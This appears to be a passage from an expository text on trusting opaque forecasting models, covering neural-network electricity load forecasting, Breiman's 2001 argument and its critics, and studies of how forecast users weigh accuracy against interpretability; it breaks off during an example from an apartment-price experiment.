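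The system needed a temperature for every future hour, but weather services often gave only the next day's high and low. Another network therefore estimated the hourly temperatures from the previous day's readings and the predicted high and low. The program then rescaled these estimates so that their high and low matched the forecast. If the estimates ranged from 4 to 12 degrees and the weather service predicted 2 to 14, a linear rescaling would change 10 degrees to 2 + (10 − 4) × 12/8 = 11.

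The third version was much simpler. Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam (1998), in *ANNSTLF*, replaced the modules with two networks, one forecasting the load and the other forecasting the change in load. Suppose the load at 9 a.m. today was 4,900 megawatts. The first network forecasts 5,000 for the same hour tomorrow, and the second forecasts a rise of 300, which makes 5,200. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined forecast is 0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 5,200 = 5,080. If the actual load is 5,150, the second network was closer, and the program gives it somewhat more weight the next day.

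An operator can follow that last step, much as a manager could follow the combined forecasts that Foster, Collopy and Ungar produced in 1992. She can see that the system has begun to favour the forecast of change, which is useful when the weather is changing. She can also follow how Khotanzad and colleagues adjusted the temperature for wind and humidity before it entered the networks, and how they treated holidays with a separate calculation. But she cannot see the reasons for the 5,000 and the 300.

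Daily updating makes those reasons harder to extract. Craven's tree for the dollar-mark network described one fixed set of weights. If a tree were extracted from ANNSTLF on Monday, the network would have changed by Friday, and someone would have to check whether the tree still matched it.

Researchers still use the two-network design. In a thesis at the University of New Brunswick, Emani (2025) forecast the load on twelve distribution lines in Barbados with one recurrent network for the level and another for the change. He weighted and combined the two forecasts by recursive least squares, which recalculates the weights after every observation to minimise the squared errors so far. The method commonly discounts older errors. If the discount is 10 percent a day, an error from ten days ago counts about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) as much as today's.

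### How many utilities, and how much better

The number of utilities with ANNSTLF grew quickly. The 1995 paper reports that 20 had installed it, though only "several" were using it on-line. Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and colleagues (1997), in *ANNSTLF*, report 32 users and tests on data from ten utilities. The 1998 paper reports 35 users across the United States and Canada. Other networks were in use or development too. Papalexopoulos, Hao and Peng (1994), in *An implementation of a neural network based load forecasting model*, built one for the control centre of Pacific Gas and Electric in California, and the equipment maker ABB supplied another, which it describes in *Neural network based short-term electric load forecasting*.

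Adoption is limited evidence of ANNSTLF's accuracy, because EPRI helped develop the system and had reason to promote it, and a count of users leaves out any utility that tried it and gave it up. The developers reported that its on-line forecasts were better than those of the other packages the utilities used. Although this is their own account, the claim is stronger than most in the literature of the time, because the forecasts were for days that had not yet happened, so nobody could have tuned the network to the answers.

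The size of the gain depends on how good the older method was. McMenamin and Monforte (1998), in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, found only modest improvements over well-specified regressions that already allowed for non-linear effects and interactions between variables. In the airline study, similarly, a regression with the right lags did as well as a network, but electricity load is non-linear, so here the network kept a modest advantage. Even that can be worth having, because a utility makes the same forecast every day.

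Abdel-Aal, at King Fahd University in Saudi Arabia, forecast the next hour's load with a flexible alternative to neural networks called abductive networks, which a program builds from small polynomial equations. His forecasts had an error of 1.14 percent, lower than that of neural networks on the same utility's data.

Hippert, Pedreira and Souza (2001), in *Neural networks for short-term load forecasting*, examined why some forecasters remained sceptical after many reports of success. They judged many of the proposed networks too large for their data and many of the tests inadequate. Adya and Collopy had found similar problems in business forecasting. Both criticisms apply to the Seattle study, which used 26 weights for a few dozen daily peaks and compared forecasts over six days.

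Short tests are less of a concern once a system is in daily use. A published test may cover only six days, but a utility that installs a network gets another result every evening. If the network is oversized and forecasts badly, the utility will find out, provided that it compares the forecasts with actual demand.

### Keeping score every day

Suppose a network's daily error is on average one percentage point lower than that of a utility's old method, but the difference varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two points. After six days the standard error of the average difference is 2/√6, or about 0.8 points, so the advantage could easily be luck. After 30 days it is 2/√30, or less than 0.4 points, and the advantage is fairly clear. In practice it takes longer, because errors tend to persist through spells of unusual weather. A company that forecasts monthly sales would need two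 and a half years to collect 30 results.

The utility can also keep its old method running alongside the network. Park and colleagues needed three to seven hours of computing to train a network, but the trained network produced a forecast in at most ten milliseconds. After training, running both methods takes almost no extra computing. If the network's forecasts get worse, the operator can go back to the old method, whose record she knows.

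Operators can also override the network. Hsu and Ho, in *Fuzzy expert systems*, describe operators at many utilities who corrected the computer's forecast during the day, using the last few hours' results and their own rules of thumb. If the load has run 3 percent above the forecast since dawn, an operator may raise the afternoon forecast without knowing why the network was low. Hsu and Ho wrote a program to make such corrections with explicit rules, which people could read regardless of how the original forecast was produced.

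With these checks in place, a utility had good grounds to rely on a network it could not interpret. The objection that nobody can foresee a model's failures is much weaker if the failures are small, show up within a day and leave time for a correction. The objection that experts cannot use what they know is also weaker when they correct the output every afternoon. Neither check explains why demand behaves as it does, but the control room mainly needs the forecast.

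### When demand changes overnight

A low average error for the year can include a large error on the day when accuracy matters most. A forecaster who is wrong by 1.96 percent on 364 days and by 15 percent on the coldest one averages 2.0 percent for the year. On that coldest day, heating demand is at its highest and the utility has the least capacity to spare. Park and colleagues warned that their network would make large errors on inputs unlike any in its training data, a weakness that researchers have since tested in neural weather models. The network's output also passed through a logistic function, so its forecasts could not exceed a fixed maximum, as was true of Patil's.

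The checks work worst when the cause of a change is not among the inputs. In the spring of 2020 governments closed offices and schools within days, and neither the temperature nor the calendar gave a network any sign of it. Suppose that on such a day the load at 9 a.m. drops from 10,000 megawatts to 9,000 and stays there, and that the program removes half of its remaining error each day:

| Day | Network's forecast | Error (%) | Same hour last week | Error (%) |
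|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 11.1 | 10,000 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 9,500 | 5.6 | 10,000 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 9,250 | 2.8 | 10,000 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 9,125 | 1.4 | 10,000 | 11.1 |

Daily scoring reveals the problem only after the first bad forecast. The fallback does not help, because it relies on the same history and, in this example, recovers more slowly than the network. Two methods that usually give similar forecasts can both be wrong on an unusual day, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

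Only the operator could have known on the first morning that the offices were shut. A readable model would have made her knowledge easier to use. If a regression adds 800 megawatts for a working day, she can remove that term. She can do something similar with a network by changing its inputs. Park and colleagues trained separate networks for days with different load patterns, so an operator with such a set could also run the Sunday network on a Tuesday. People confined to their homes on a Tuesday may not use electricity as they do on a Sunday, so the result would be a guess, but a better one than the forecast for an ordinary Tuesday.

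Slower changes cause forecast errors too. If a utility starts to charge a different price each hour, customers will move some of their use to cheap hours, and any model fitted to records from the years of fixed prices will become less accurate. EPRI now lists changes in the accuracy of short-term forecasts, including during extreme weather, among the problems it wants to help its members with.

Data centres are a newer source of load with little history. Markovic (2025), in *Forecasting Data Center Load for Operations*, a presentation for EPRI, studied day-ahead forecasts of their load, beginning with persistence forecasts, which repeat recent values. She found that the characteristics of the data centre affected accuracy more than the choice of model did, and that forecasts for a group of sites were more accurate than forecasts for one. Grouping would improve accuracy if errors at different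 sites partly cancel. If 16 equal sites each had a typical error of 20 percent, independent of the others, the total would have a typical error of about 20/√16, or 5 percent. Sites that run the same company's software may rise and fall together, and then the errors cancel much less. Markovic also found that a short record gave about the same accuracy as a longer one, so a utility need not wait a year to start forecasting a new site and scoring the results.

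## Breiman's defence of accurate black boxes in 2001, and the replies

A utility that could not interpret its load-forecasting network relied instead on the network's daily record of accuracy. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that people should rely on a model's record on new data. *Statistical Science* published his article with four replies and his rejoinder.

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98 percent assume a formula for how the data arise, such as a linear regression, then fit its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. The other 2 percent, along with many people in other fields, treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. His examples of such procedures included neural networks.

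Breiman's views came from thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead so that health alerts could go out earlier. The analysts had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large linear regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The regressions gave too many false alarms, and he called the project a failure. In another project, he built a decision tree that detected chlorine in chemical compounds with 95 percent accuracy, after standard formulas had proved hard to adapt to the data. Clients paid him for good solutions, and he judged a solution by its accuracy on withheld data.

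### Nature as a black box

Breiman starts from the idea that nature is itself a black box that turns inputs into outputs through a mostly hidden mechanism. The coefficients of a regression show how the regression works, but an analyst can learn about nature from them only if the regression imitates nature well. The most direct way to check this is to compare the regression's predictions with what happens.

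A readable model that predicts badly can therefore give its reader wrong information. Breiman thought that statisticians' usual checks rarely caught this. He once simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of non-linearity, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the non-linearity was extreme. He also recalled a study that regressed pay at a university on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. They may have been right, but Breiman complained that analysts of the time drew such conclusions without checking whether a linear model suited the data.

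Breiman next argued that many different models often fit equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell a court very different stories about the same incident. An analyst who wants a regression with five inputs out of 30 has 142,506 to choose from, and many may have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. She would draw a different list of the important inputs from each. Breiman also fitted a small neural network 100 times to data with three inputs, with new random starting weights each time. He found 32 distinct minima with about the same test error, compared with seven local minima for the airline network.

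The airline solutions had different weights but made similar forecasts. Breiman gave no figures on whether his 32 networks agreed about individual cases. If they did, a user should ignore the weights but could still study how the output changes with the inputs. If they did not, equal error rates would be less reassuring, because two models that are each wrong in 10 percent of yes-or-no cases can disagree in as many as 20 percent.

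Breiman's last step was to choose the most accurate model first and try to understand it afterwards. He preferred the random forest, which grows many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten of his datasets. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent on letter recognition, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent on diabetes.

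None of those ten datasets was a time series. The theory behind such methods assumes that cases come independently from one unchanging distribution, and monthly airline traffic violates both assumptions. The ozone project, which did test its forecasts on later years, was the one that failed. Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict was also doubtful for everyday business forecasting, where simple methods had just done well in the M3 competition.

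### What a forest found in the hepatitis data

Breiman's best example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Each record had 19 variables, which he referred to by number. He compared a random forest with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of death by passing a weighted sum of the variables through the logistic function. The patient counts below are calculated from his percentages.

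| Method | Variables used | Error (%) | Patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9 | 35 |
| Predicting survival for everyone | none | 20.6 | 32 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3 | 30 |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4 | 27 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7 | 24 |
| Forest | 12 or 17 | 14.3 | 22 |
| Forest | all 19 | 12.3 | 19 |

The coefficients of the full regression, divided by their standard errors, suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the most important. But a regression with only those two did worse than predicting that everyone would survive, so a doctor who trusted the coefficients would have concentrated on the wrong measurements.

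To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients left out of each tree's training data and recorded how much the error rose. Shuffling variable 12 or 17 raised it most. A forest using either variable alone had an error rate of 14.3 percent, and one using both did no better.

This supports Breiman's claim that an analyst can learn from a black box. It also weakens the case for keeping the black box, because a logistic regression on variable 12 alone misclassifies only about five more patients than the full forest. He chose that variable after studying all the patients, so this comparison may slightly understate the regression's errors. Similarly, studying the networks fitted to the airline data led Faraway and Chatfield to a four-number regression.

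The random forest could not show why variable 12 mattered. Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, so either can replace the other as a predictor. A doctor cannot tell from how well they predict death which of them to treat, if either.

The Rashomon effect also applies to Breiman's own explanations. If many accurate models use different inputs, a list of important inputs taken from one of them is only one of several possible lists. Breiman suggested averaging over many competing models, which makes the list more stable. But the list still describes only what the models use, and he conceded in his rejoinder that variable importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

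### Four replies and a rejoinder

Bradic and Zhu (2021) recall in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"* that statisticians responded to Breiman's article with slight optimism, some scepticism and plenty of disbelief.

D. R. Cox of Oxford disagreed most strongly. He wanted to start from a scientific question and use models that describe something of the underlying process. But he accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical method is sometimes better. He suggested short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as examples, provided that someone checks that the predictor remains stable and recalibrates it when necessary. Breiman complained that Cox had picked two of the less interesting uses of algorithms. For forecasters, though, this was a large concession, because predicting the next day's electricity demand is the same kind of problem,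 and utilities were already checking and updating their networks as Cox advised.

Cox's main objection was that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data. He asked how the British epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, would develop, and how much cancer the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by 10 percent. Breiman agreed that such predictions need scientific knowledge as well as data.

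The X-ray question is about what would happen if someone acted differently. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman’s “Statistical Modeling”*, remembers first reading Breiman's article as an attempt to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. He was unhappy with how much it emphasised prediction. The distinction matters to a shopkeeper who has always raised her prices just before Christmas. An accurate model may learn that high prices go with high sales. It will forecast next December well as long as she keeps to her habit, but it would mislead her if she used it to decide whether to raise prices in March.

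Bradley Efron of Stanford warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into the old method. He also warned that complicated methods are harder to criticise. He wrote that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes", and thought accurate prediction is enough only occasionally, as when the post office wants a machine to read handwritten addresses.

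Breiman answered that physicists accept equations that are extremely hard to interpret because they describe the world better than simple ones do. The comparison is limited, because physicists derive the equations for a molecule from general laws tested in many other settings, which gives them some reason to expect the equations to work for a new molecule. A random forest or neural network is fitted to one set of records, and a user has no comparable reason to trust it outside the conditions those records cover.

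Breiman also described how he came to believe in neural networks. He went to a conference in 1992 as a sceptic and heard speaker after speaker report better test accuracy than he had ever seen. Some of those successes were surely real, but conference talks tend to leave out the networks that failed, so the talks were the kind of evidence Efron was warning about.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked for Fair, Isaac, a company that sold credit scores, largely agreed with Breiman. But he had learned from experience that a test sample comes from today's customers and that customers change. The company therefore rebuilt some of its main models every 18 to 24 months. It also limited the influence of single inputs and made sure that a worse payment record always lowered the score. Such limits build expert knowledge into a model, which critics said could not be done with a network.

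Hoadley had also built a scorecard that added up points for 27 characteristics of a customer, using 162 weights. On the same data it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. He then tested it on samples taken one, two and three years later, and it beat a smaller scorecard every time. For anyone who plans to use a model for years, testing on later samples is more useful than Breiman's practice of setting aside a random tenth of the records.

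Hoadley drew from such experience what he jokingly called the Ping-Pong theorem. If Fair, Isaac showed Breiman its best result, he could beat it with a forest, and if he showed the company his, it could beat him with a readable scorecard. The theorem is a good answer to the claim that accurate models have to be unreadable. But if both sides kept adjusting their models to win on the same test data, those data would no longer test either model fairly.

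Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac was an exception and that modellers could "finesse" interpretability. He described a money manager who fitted decision trees to the inputs and outputs of his neural networks and showed the trees to his clients. "Keeps them happy!" the manager said. TREPAN does roughly the same thing, but Breiman mentioned no check on how often the trees agreed with the networks, so the trees that reassured the clients may not have reflected how the networks produced their outputs.

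Emanuel Parzen of Texas A&M University welcomed Breiman's methods. Breiman had named two goals of data analysis, prediction and information, but Parzen preferred to call them management and science. The aim of management, he wrote, is useful predictions in the short run, while the aim of science is lasting knowledge of how nature works. In these terms, a control room that forecasts tomorrow's load is doing management. Moody's economists were doing both, since they also wanted to know why a recession was coming.

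### When a good record is enough

The economist Milton Friedman had defended a similar view in 1953, in "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. One of his examples was the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, distance = ½gt². It predicts that a ball dropped from a height of 20 metres lands after about two seconds, which is nearly right even though the ball falls through air, but it is very inaccurate for a feather. Friedman concluded that users need to know when a formula works.

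With a forecasting network, users often have only the test results to show them what those circumstances are. An invented example shows how little the results can reveal. A seaside kiosk has two formulas for forecasting its daily ice cream sales:

sales = 20 × (temperature − 10)

sales = 2 × cars in the car park

The owner tests both on four summer days, and then something changes. The last two rows of the table give two alternative fifth days.

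| Day | Temperature (°C) | Cars | Temperature formula | Car formula | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 65 | 120 | 130 | 125 |
| 2 | 20 | 95 | 200 | 190 | 195 |
| 3 | 24 | 150 | 280 | 300 | 290 |
| 4 | 28 | 170 | 360 | 340 | 350 |
| 5, if half the car park closes and a bus service starts | 24 | 70 | 280 | 140 | 285 |
| 5, if a landslip blocks the coast road | 28 | 10 | 360 | 20 | 30 |

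Over the four test days, each formula has an average error of 7.5 ice creams. If visitors start coming by bus, the car formula is wrong by 145. If the road is blocked, the temperature formula is wrong by 330. More summer days like the first four would not have helped the owner choose between the formulas, because warm weather and full car parks always came together.

Being able to read the formulas does help her, because she knows about the bus and can guess which formula will fail. If they were networks with hundreds of weights, she could still get the same information by entering 24 degrees and 70 cars into each and comparing the results, but she would have to think of the bus first.

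A record is also misleading if someone selected it from many attempts. Suppose an investor tries 20 worthless models that randomly guess each month whether a price will rise or fall. Each model has a 7 percent chance of being right in at least nine months out of twelve. If the models guess independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 78 percent. The investor who keeps that model can expect it to be right in six months of the following year. Hoadley admitted that analysts in industry and universities sometimes peek at the test sample while they adjust a model, which has a similar effect. The daily results a utility collects do not have this flaw, because they played no part in the choice of model.

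Finally, the score has to measure what the user stands to lose. Suppose the kiosk also sells sandwiches, and an unsold sandwich costs the owner $3 while a missed sale costs her $1. A model that always forecasts 10 too many costs her $30 a day, and one that always forecasts 10 too few costs her $10, though their errors are the same size on average. Hoadley described a similar problem in credit card fraud. The staff could investigate only 0.5 percent of transactions, so the useful measure was how much money the company saved by checking the ones the model flagged. The model with the fewest errors overall was not necessarily the best by that measure.

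### Reliability without insight

Philosophers have asked when a good record justifies belief. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. They argue this person can still be justified in believing the results if the process is reliable.

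They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup tomorrow more likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The worthless model is like the bad machine, because guessing nine months correctly does not make it more likely to guess the next one.

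In the traditional version of this theory, the believer does not have to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models have in common.
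- The past successes and failures of the techniques that went into the simulation.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own for most simulations.

Their example of robustness comes from two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional model had 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected. This is encouraging, but the simulations shared the same starting conditions, so an error in those could have made both wrong, just as the office closures made both load forecasts wrong.

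The list gives less support to a forecasting network than to a simulation. Validation works the same way for both, by scoring forecasts against what happened. But a simulation usually puts an established theory into code, so verifying the code gives the results some of the theory's credibility. A network has no such theory behind it, so verification shows only that the computer did the calculations correctly. Robustness analysis can also count against a network, as when adding two hidden neurons to one of the airline networks ruined its forecasts.

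The philosophers' definition of opacity also doesn't cover what bothered the airline manager, which is that the network's steps mean nothing to her. She can check every step of the nine-weight network, so by their definition it is hardly opaque.

Durán and Formanek cannot say how much reliability each source provides, or where the chain of justification ends. They also accept that the balance between sources depends on the subject. They write that in climate science, where data are scarce, expert knowledge has to count for more than validation. It also has to count for more at a company that makes one forecast a year, because the company would need a decade to collect ten results.

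### The case for readable models, and how readers go wrong

*Principles of Forecasting*, a handbook edited by J. Scott Armstrong and published in the same year as Breiman's article, was more cautious. It advised forecasters to use simple methods unless evidence favoured a more complex one, and to consider whether users would understand and accept a method. Under this advice, forecasters could use a neural network, but they first needed evidence that it was better than a simpler method.

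William Remus and Marcus O'Connor, who had worked with Hill on the favourable 1996 study, wrote the handbook's chapter on neural networks. They recommended networks mainly for monthly and quarterly series, series with sudden jumps, and forecasts several periods ahead. The last recommendation fits badly with the airline study, in which networks did worst when they forecast far ahead using their own earlier forecasts as inputs. Remus and O'Connor also advised modellers to build plausible networks so that people would accept them.

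Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that for serious decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice, people should design models that are interpretable from the start. She thinks that explaining a black box afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Her position directly contradicts Breiman's advice to find the most accurate model first and understand it later.

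*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case and adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements. In high-stakes decisions, even one error may be unacceptable. Its example is the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company. The paper's definition of "black box" includes any model whose owner keeps it secret. Such a model might be simple, but people deciding whether to stay indoors cannot inspect it.

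Breiman's Rashomon effect supports Rudin's side, and she has used it herself. If many models of a problem have nearly the lowest possible error, there is a fair chance that one of them is readable. The airline regression and Hoadley's scorecard are examples, although the scorecard has 162 weights and can be read only a piece at a time. Each problem has to be checked separately for a good readable model, but according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most people who use machine learning do not even try to build one.

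But a readable model can mislead people, because they check its reasons against what they already believe and will accept a false one that sounds plausible. The kiosk's car formula seems to imply that every car brings two customers. The bank would believe this, but it is false if most customers are locals who walk to the beach in the same weather that fills the car park. In the hepatitis data, a doctor might easily have thought of a medical explanation for variables 7 and 11.

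People also read more into a model than it contains. Breiman studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed a large decision tree to a group of the state's judges. One branch separated out cases from a district he called District N, because delays were longer there. He deliberately made no comment about it. On his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The tree showed only that cases there took longer. The district might have had too few judges or more complicated cases, but the judge saw confirmation of what he already believed and had no reason to look for another explanation. Breiman told the story to show how easy trees are to interpret, but it also shows how easily a reader can misinterpret one. Researchers have since run experiments on how often readers notice a model's errors.

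## What forecast users ask for, and what explanations do to their trust

Breiman and his critics argued about when people should rely on a model they cannot read. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to study the separate question of whether people do rely on such models. People can accept a bad forecast and reject a good one, so high acceptance is not evidence that a forecast is good. Armstrong (2001) similarly warned in his handbook chapter *Selecting Forecasting Methods* that a method's popularity may have nothing to do with its success.

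### Accuracy first, with ease not far behind

Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, asked people at a forecasting conference in Quebec City to list the criteria they would use to judge methods that forecast a series from its own past. They kept 145 replies, 70 from academics and 75 from practitioners. Accuracy appeared on all but 19 lists, ease of interpretation on 55 (26 academics and 29 practitioners), cost or time on 49, and ease of use on 44 (26 academics and 18 practitioners).

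The 55 people who mentioned ease of interpretation did so unprompted, which is better evidence that they cared about it than ticks on a printed form would be. But people wrote down only what came to mind, so some of the other 90 may have cared about it too. Carbone and Armstrong also wondered whether people acted on the preferences they expressed.

Yokum and Armstrong (1995), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked respondents to rate thirteen listed criteria from 1 (unimportant) to 7 (important). They sent 738 questionnaires, mostly to members of a forecasting institute, and received 322 replies. In the table, "decision makers" are people who use forecasts, and "practitioners" are people who prepare them.

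| Criterion | All 322 | 40 decision makers | 133 practitioners | 55 educators | 94 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.20 | 6.20 | 6.10 | 6.09 | 6.39 |
| Ease of interpretation | 5.69 | 5.82 | 5.67 | 5.89 | 5.54 |
| Ease of use | 5.54 | 5.84 | 5.39 | 5.77 | 5.47 |
| Theoretical relevance | 4.40 | 3.72 | 4.43 | 4.20 | 4.81 |

All four groups rated accuracy highest. Decision makers rated ease of interpretation only 0.38 points lower than accuracy, while researchers rated it 0.85 points lower. The groups' ratings of ease of interpretation did not differ significantly, but decision makers rated ease of use significantly higher than researchers did, and theoretical relevance significantly lower.

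Forecast users wanted a method that is easy to interpret, but cared much less whether it had a basis in theory. Among the four complaints about networks, these preferences seem closer to the complaint that a forecaster cannot defend a network's forecast than to the complaint that people learn nothing about the series from a network.

Ratings like these cannot show how much accuracy a user would give up for a readable model, because respondents did not have to trade one for the other. All thirteen criteria averaged above 4, the middle of the scale. A manager who rates both accuracy and interpretation at 6 might or might not accept an average error of 6 percent instead of 5 to get a model she can follow.

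"Ease of interpretation" is also vague. It could mean being able to follow how a model reaches its forecast, or just being able to understand the output. A neural network's forecast of 400,000 passengers is as easy to understand as one from any other method. Yokum and Armstrong admitted that some of their phrases might be ambiguous, although no respondents complained.

They also asked 27 people at a 1993 conference to rate seven criteria in eight situations. On average, accuracy scored 5.88 and ease of interpretation 5.32. Ease of interpretation mattered more with econometric models, which forecast a series from causes such as prices, than with methods that only extend the past. When the task was to make many forecasts from long series with an econometric model, the two criteria tied at 5.68. Yokum and Armstrong suggest this is because a company may want such a model mainly to estimate how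 sales respond to its marketing, and an accurate forecast is a poor substitute for that estimate.

Of the 16 papers that compared techniques in the 1992 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 15 used accuracy as their only criterion.

### What companies used

Companies' forecasting habits suggest that opacity was a minor obstacle to the use of neural networks in business. Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 500 companies, *Forecasting Practices in US Corporations*, found that managers relied largely on their own judgement. Managers knew more about quantitative methods than in the past but did not use them more, and they often adjusted the results. The main obstacles they named were a lack of relevant data and little support from their organisations.

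Another survey of the period had somewhat different results. *Forecasting technique familiarity, satisfaction, usage, and application* (1995) reports that 207 forecasting executives relied more on quantitative techniques than their counterparts had ten years earlier, but that their forecasts were no more accurate.

Sanders and Manrodt later surveyed 240 American corporations for *Forecasting Software in Practice*. Forty-eight percent used spreadsheets to forecast, and only 10.8 percent, or about 26 companies, used commercial forecasting packages. Neural networks are awkward to train in a spreadsheet, so few of these companies are likely to have used them. The users of commercial packages had the smallest forecast errors. The software may be the reason, but companies that buy it may also have better data and more trained staff.

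Simple methods still dominated years later. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, surveyed demand planners at 200 manufacturers. Averages, exponential smoothing and similar methods that use only a series' own past produced 82.1 percent of their statistical forecasts. More advanced methods, which can use information such as planned promotions, produced 13.5 percent. Planners adjusted a statistical forecast by judgement in 44 percent of cases, used statistics alone in 29 percent and judgement alone in 26 percent.

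Many companies preferred a manager's judgement to statistical methods, even readable ones. Unlike a neural network of the 1990s, a manager can give reasons when asked, but those reasons may be incomplete or wrong.

*Forecasting practices of Canadian firms* (2001) found that senior managers in Canada frequently revised forecasts and believed that their revisions made the forecasts more accurate on average. The survey's calculations showed that the improvement varied so much that the variation might cancel the benefit.

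A company must measure its errors properly to check such beliefs, or to make much use of Breiman's advice to trust a model's record. Weller and Crone doubted that all the manufacturers they studied did so. The reported errors for individual products averaged about 40 percent, and some were so high that they suspected people had entered their accuracy instead of their error. If so, an entry of 80 percent could mean either 80 percent error or 80 percent accuracy.

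### Ignoring advice that works

Users often don't follow a computer's advice even after they have seen it forecast better than they can, which would be surprising if they cared most about accuracy. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes two earlier experiments with decision support systems (DSS), which are software that gives advice. Students trained in using computers planned production in one experiment, by Davis and Kottemann, and made forecasts in the other, by Lim and O'Connor. They kept ignoring good advice even when they could see that the computer was doing better than they were, and even when their pay depended on their performance.

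Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion, particularly when it follows an error by the algorithm. Gönül and colleagues cite evidence that human advisers gain a reputation within a few trials, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to recover. If people judge software in the same way, a load-forecasting network could lose its operators' trust after one bad morning, even if it had forecast the previous hundred well. The operators would be right to stop trusting it if the error revealed a fault likely to recur, but mistaken if their own forecasts were just as wrong on such mornings and worse on the others.

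People appear more willing to use a forecast if they can override it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, summarise earlier studies in which people resisted leaving decisions entirely to an algorithm but could support it as an aid if they could review and change its predictions. Control-room operators could override their networks' forecasts from the start.

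Gönül and colleagues report that people who use forecasting software often adjust its advice and end up with a poorer decision than if they had followed it. An operator who corrects the afternoon's load forecast has an advantage over a sales manager with only a hunch, because the operator has the morning's readings, which the program did not have when it made the forecast.

People also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. One reason, according to Gönül and colleagues, is to have somebody to blame if the decision goes wrong. The planner who leases aircraft might welcome a network's forecast for that reason and never ask how accurate the network has been.

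### Measuring whether acceptance is deserved

People reject a lot of good advice, and an explanation might persuade them to accept more of it. But if it also makes them accept more bad advice, it may do no good, as an invented case shows.

A manager receives 100 forecasts, 90 sound and 10 badly wrong. Rejecting a sound one costs her $100, and accepting a bad one costs $1,000. She accepts 70 percent of each kind without explanations and 90 percent with them.

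| | Sound forecasts rejected | Bad forecasts accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 27 | 7 | $9,700 |
| With explanations | 9 | 9 | $9,900 |

An experimenter who counted only acceptance would report a large success, even though the manager is $200 worse off. The explanations would have helped her if they had made her better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. To test this, an experimenter has to include forecasts known to be wrong and count the responses to them separately.

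### Twelve apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested directly whether being able to read a model helps people to use it. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants predicted the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression. The participants were members of the public working online, though, and house prices are not a time series.

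In the first experiment, 1,250 people each received $2.50 to take part. The regression used either two features of an apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw its predictions either with or without its coefficients. This made four groups of about 250 people, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight features of every apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so the four groups with a model received identical advice and differed only in what they could see of the model.

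The participants first practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of the new apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

An invented formula shows how such a mistake arises:

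price = $100,000 + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

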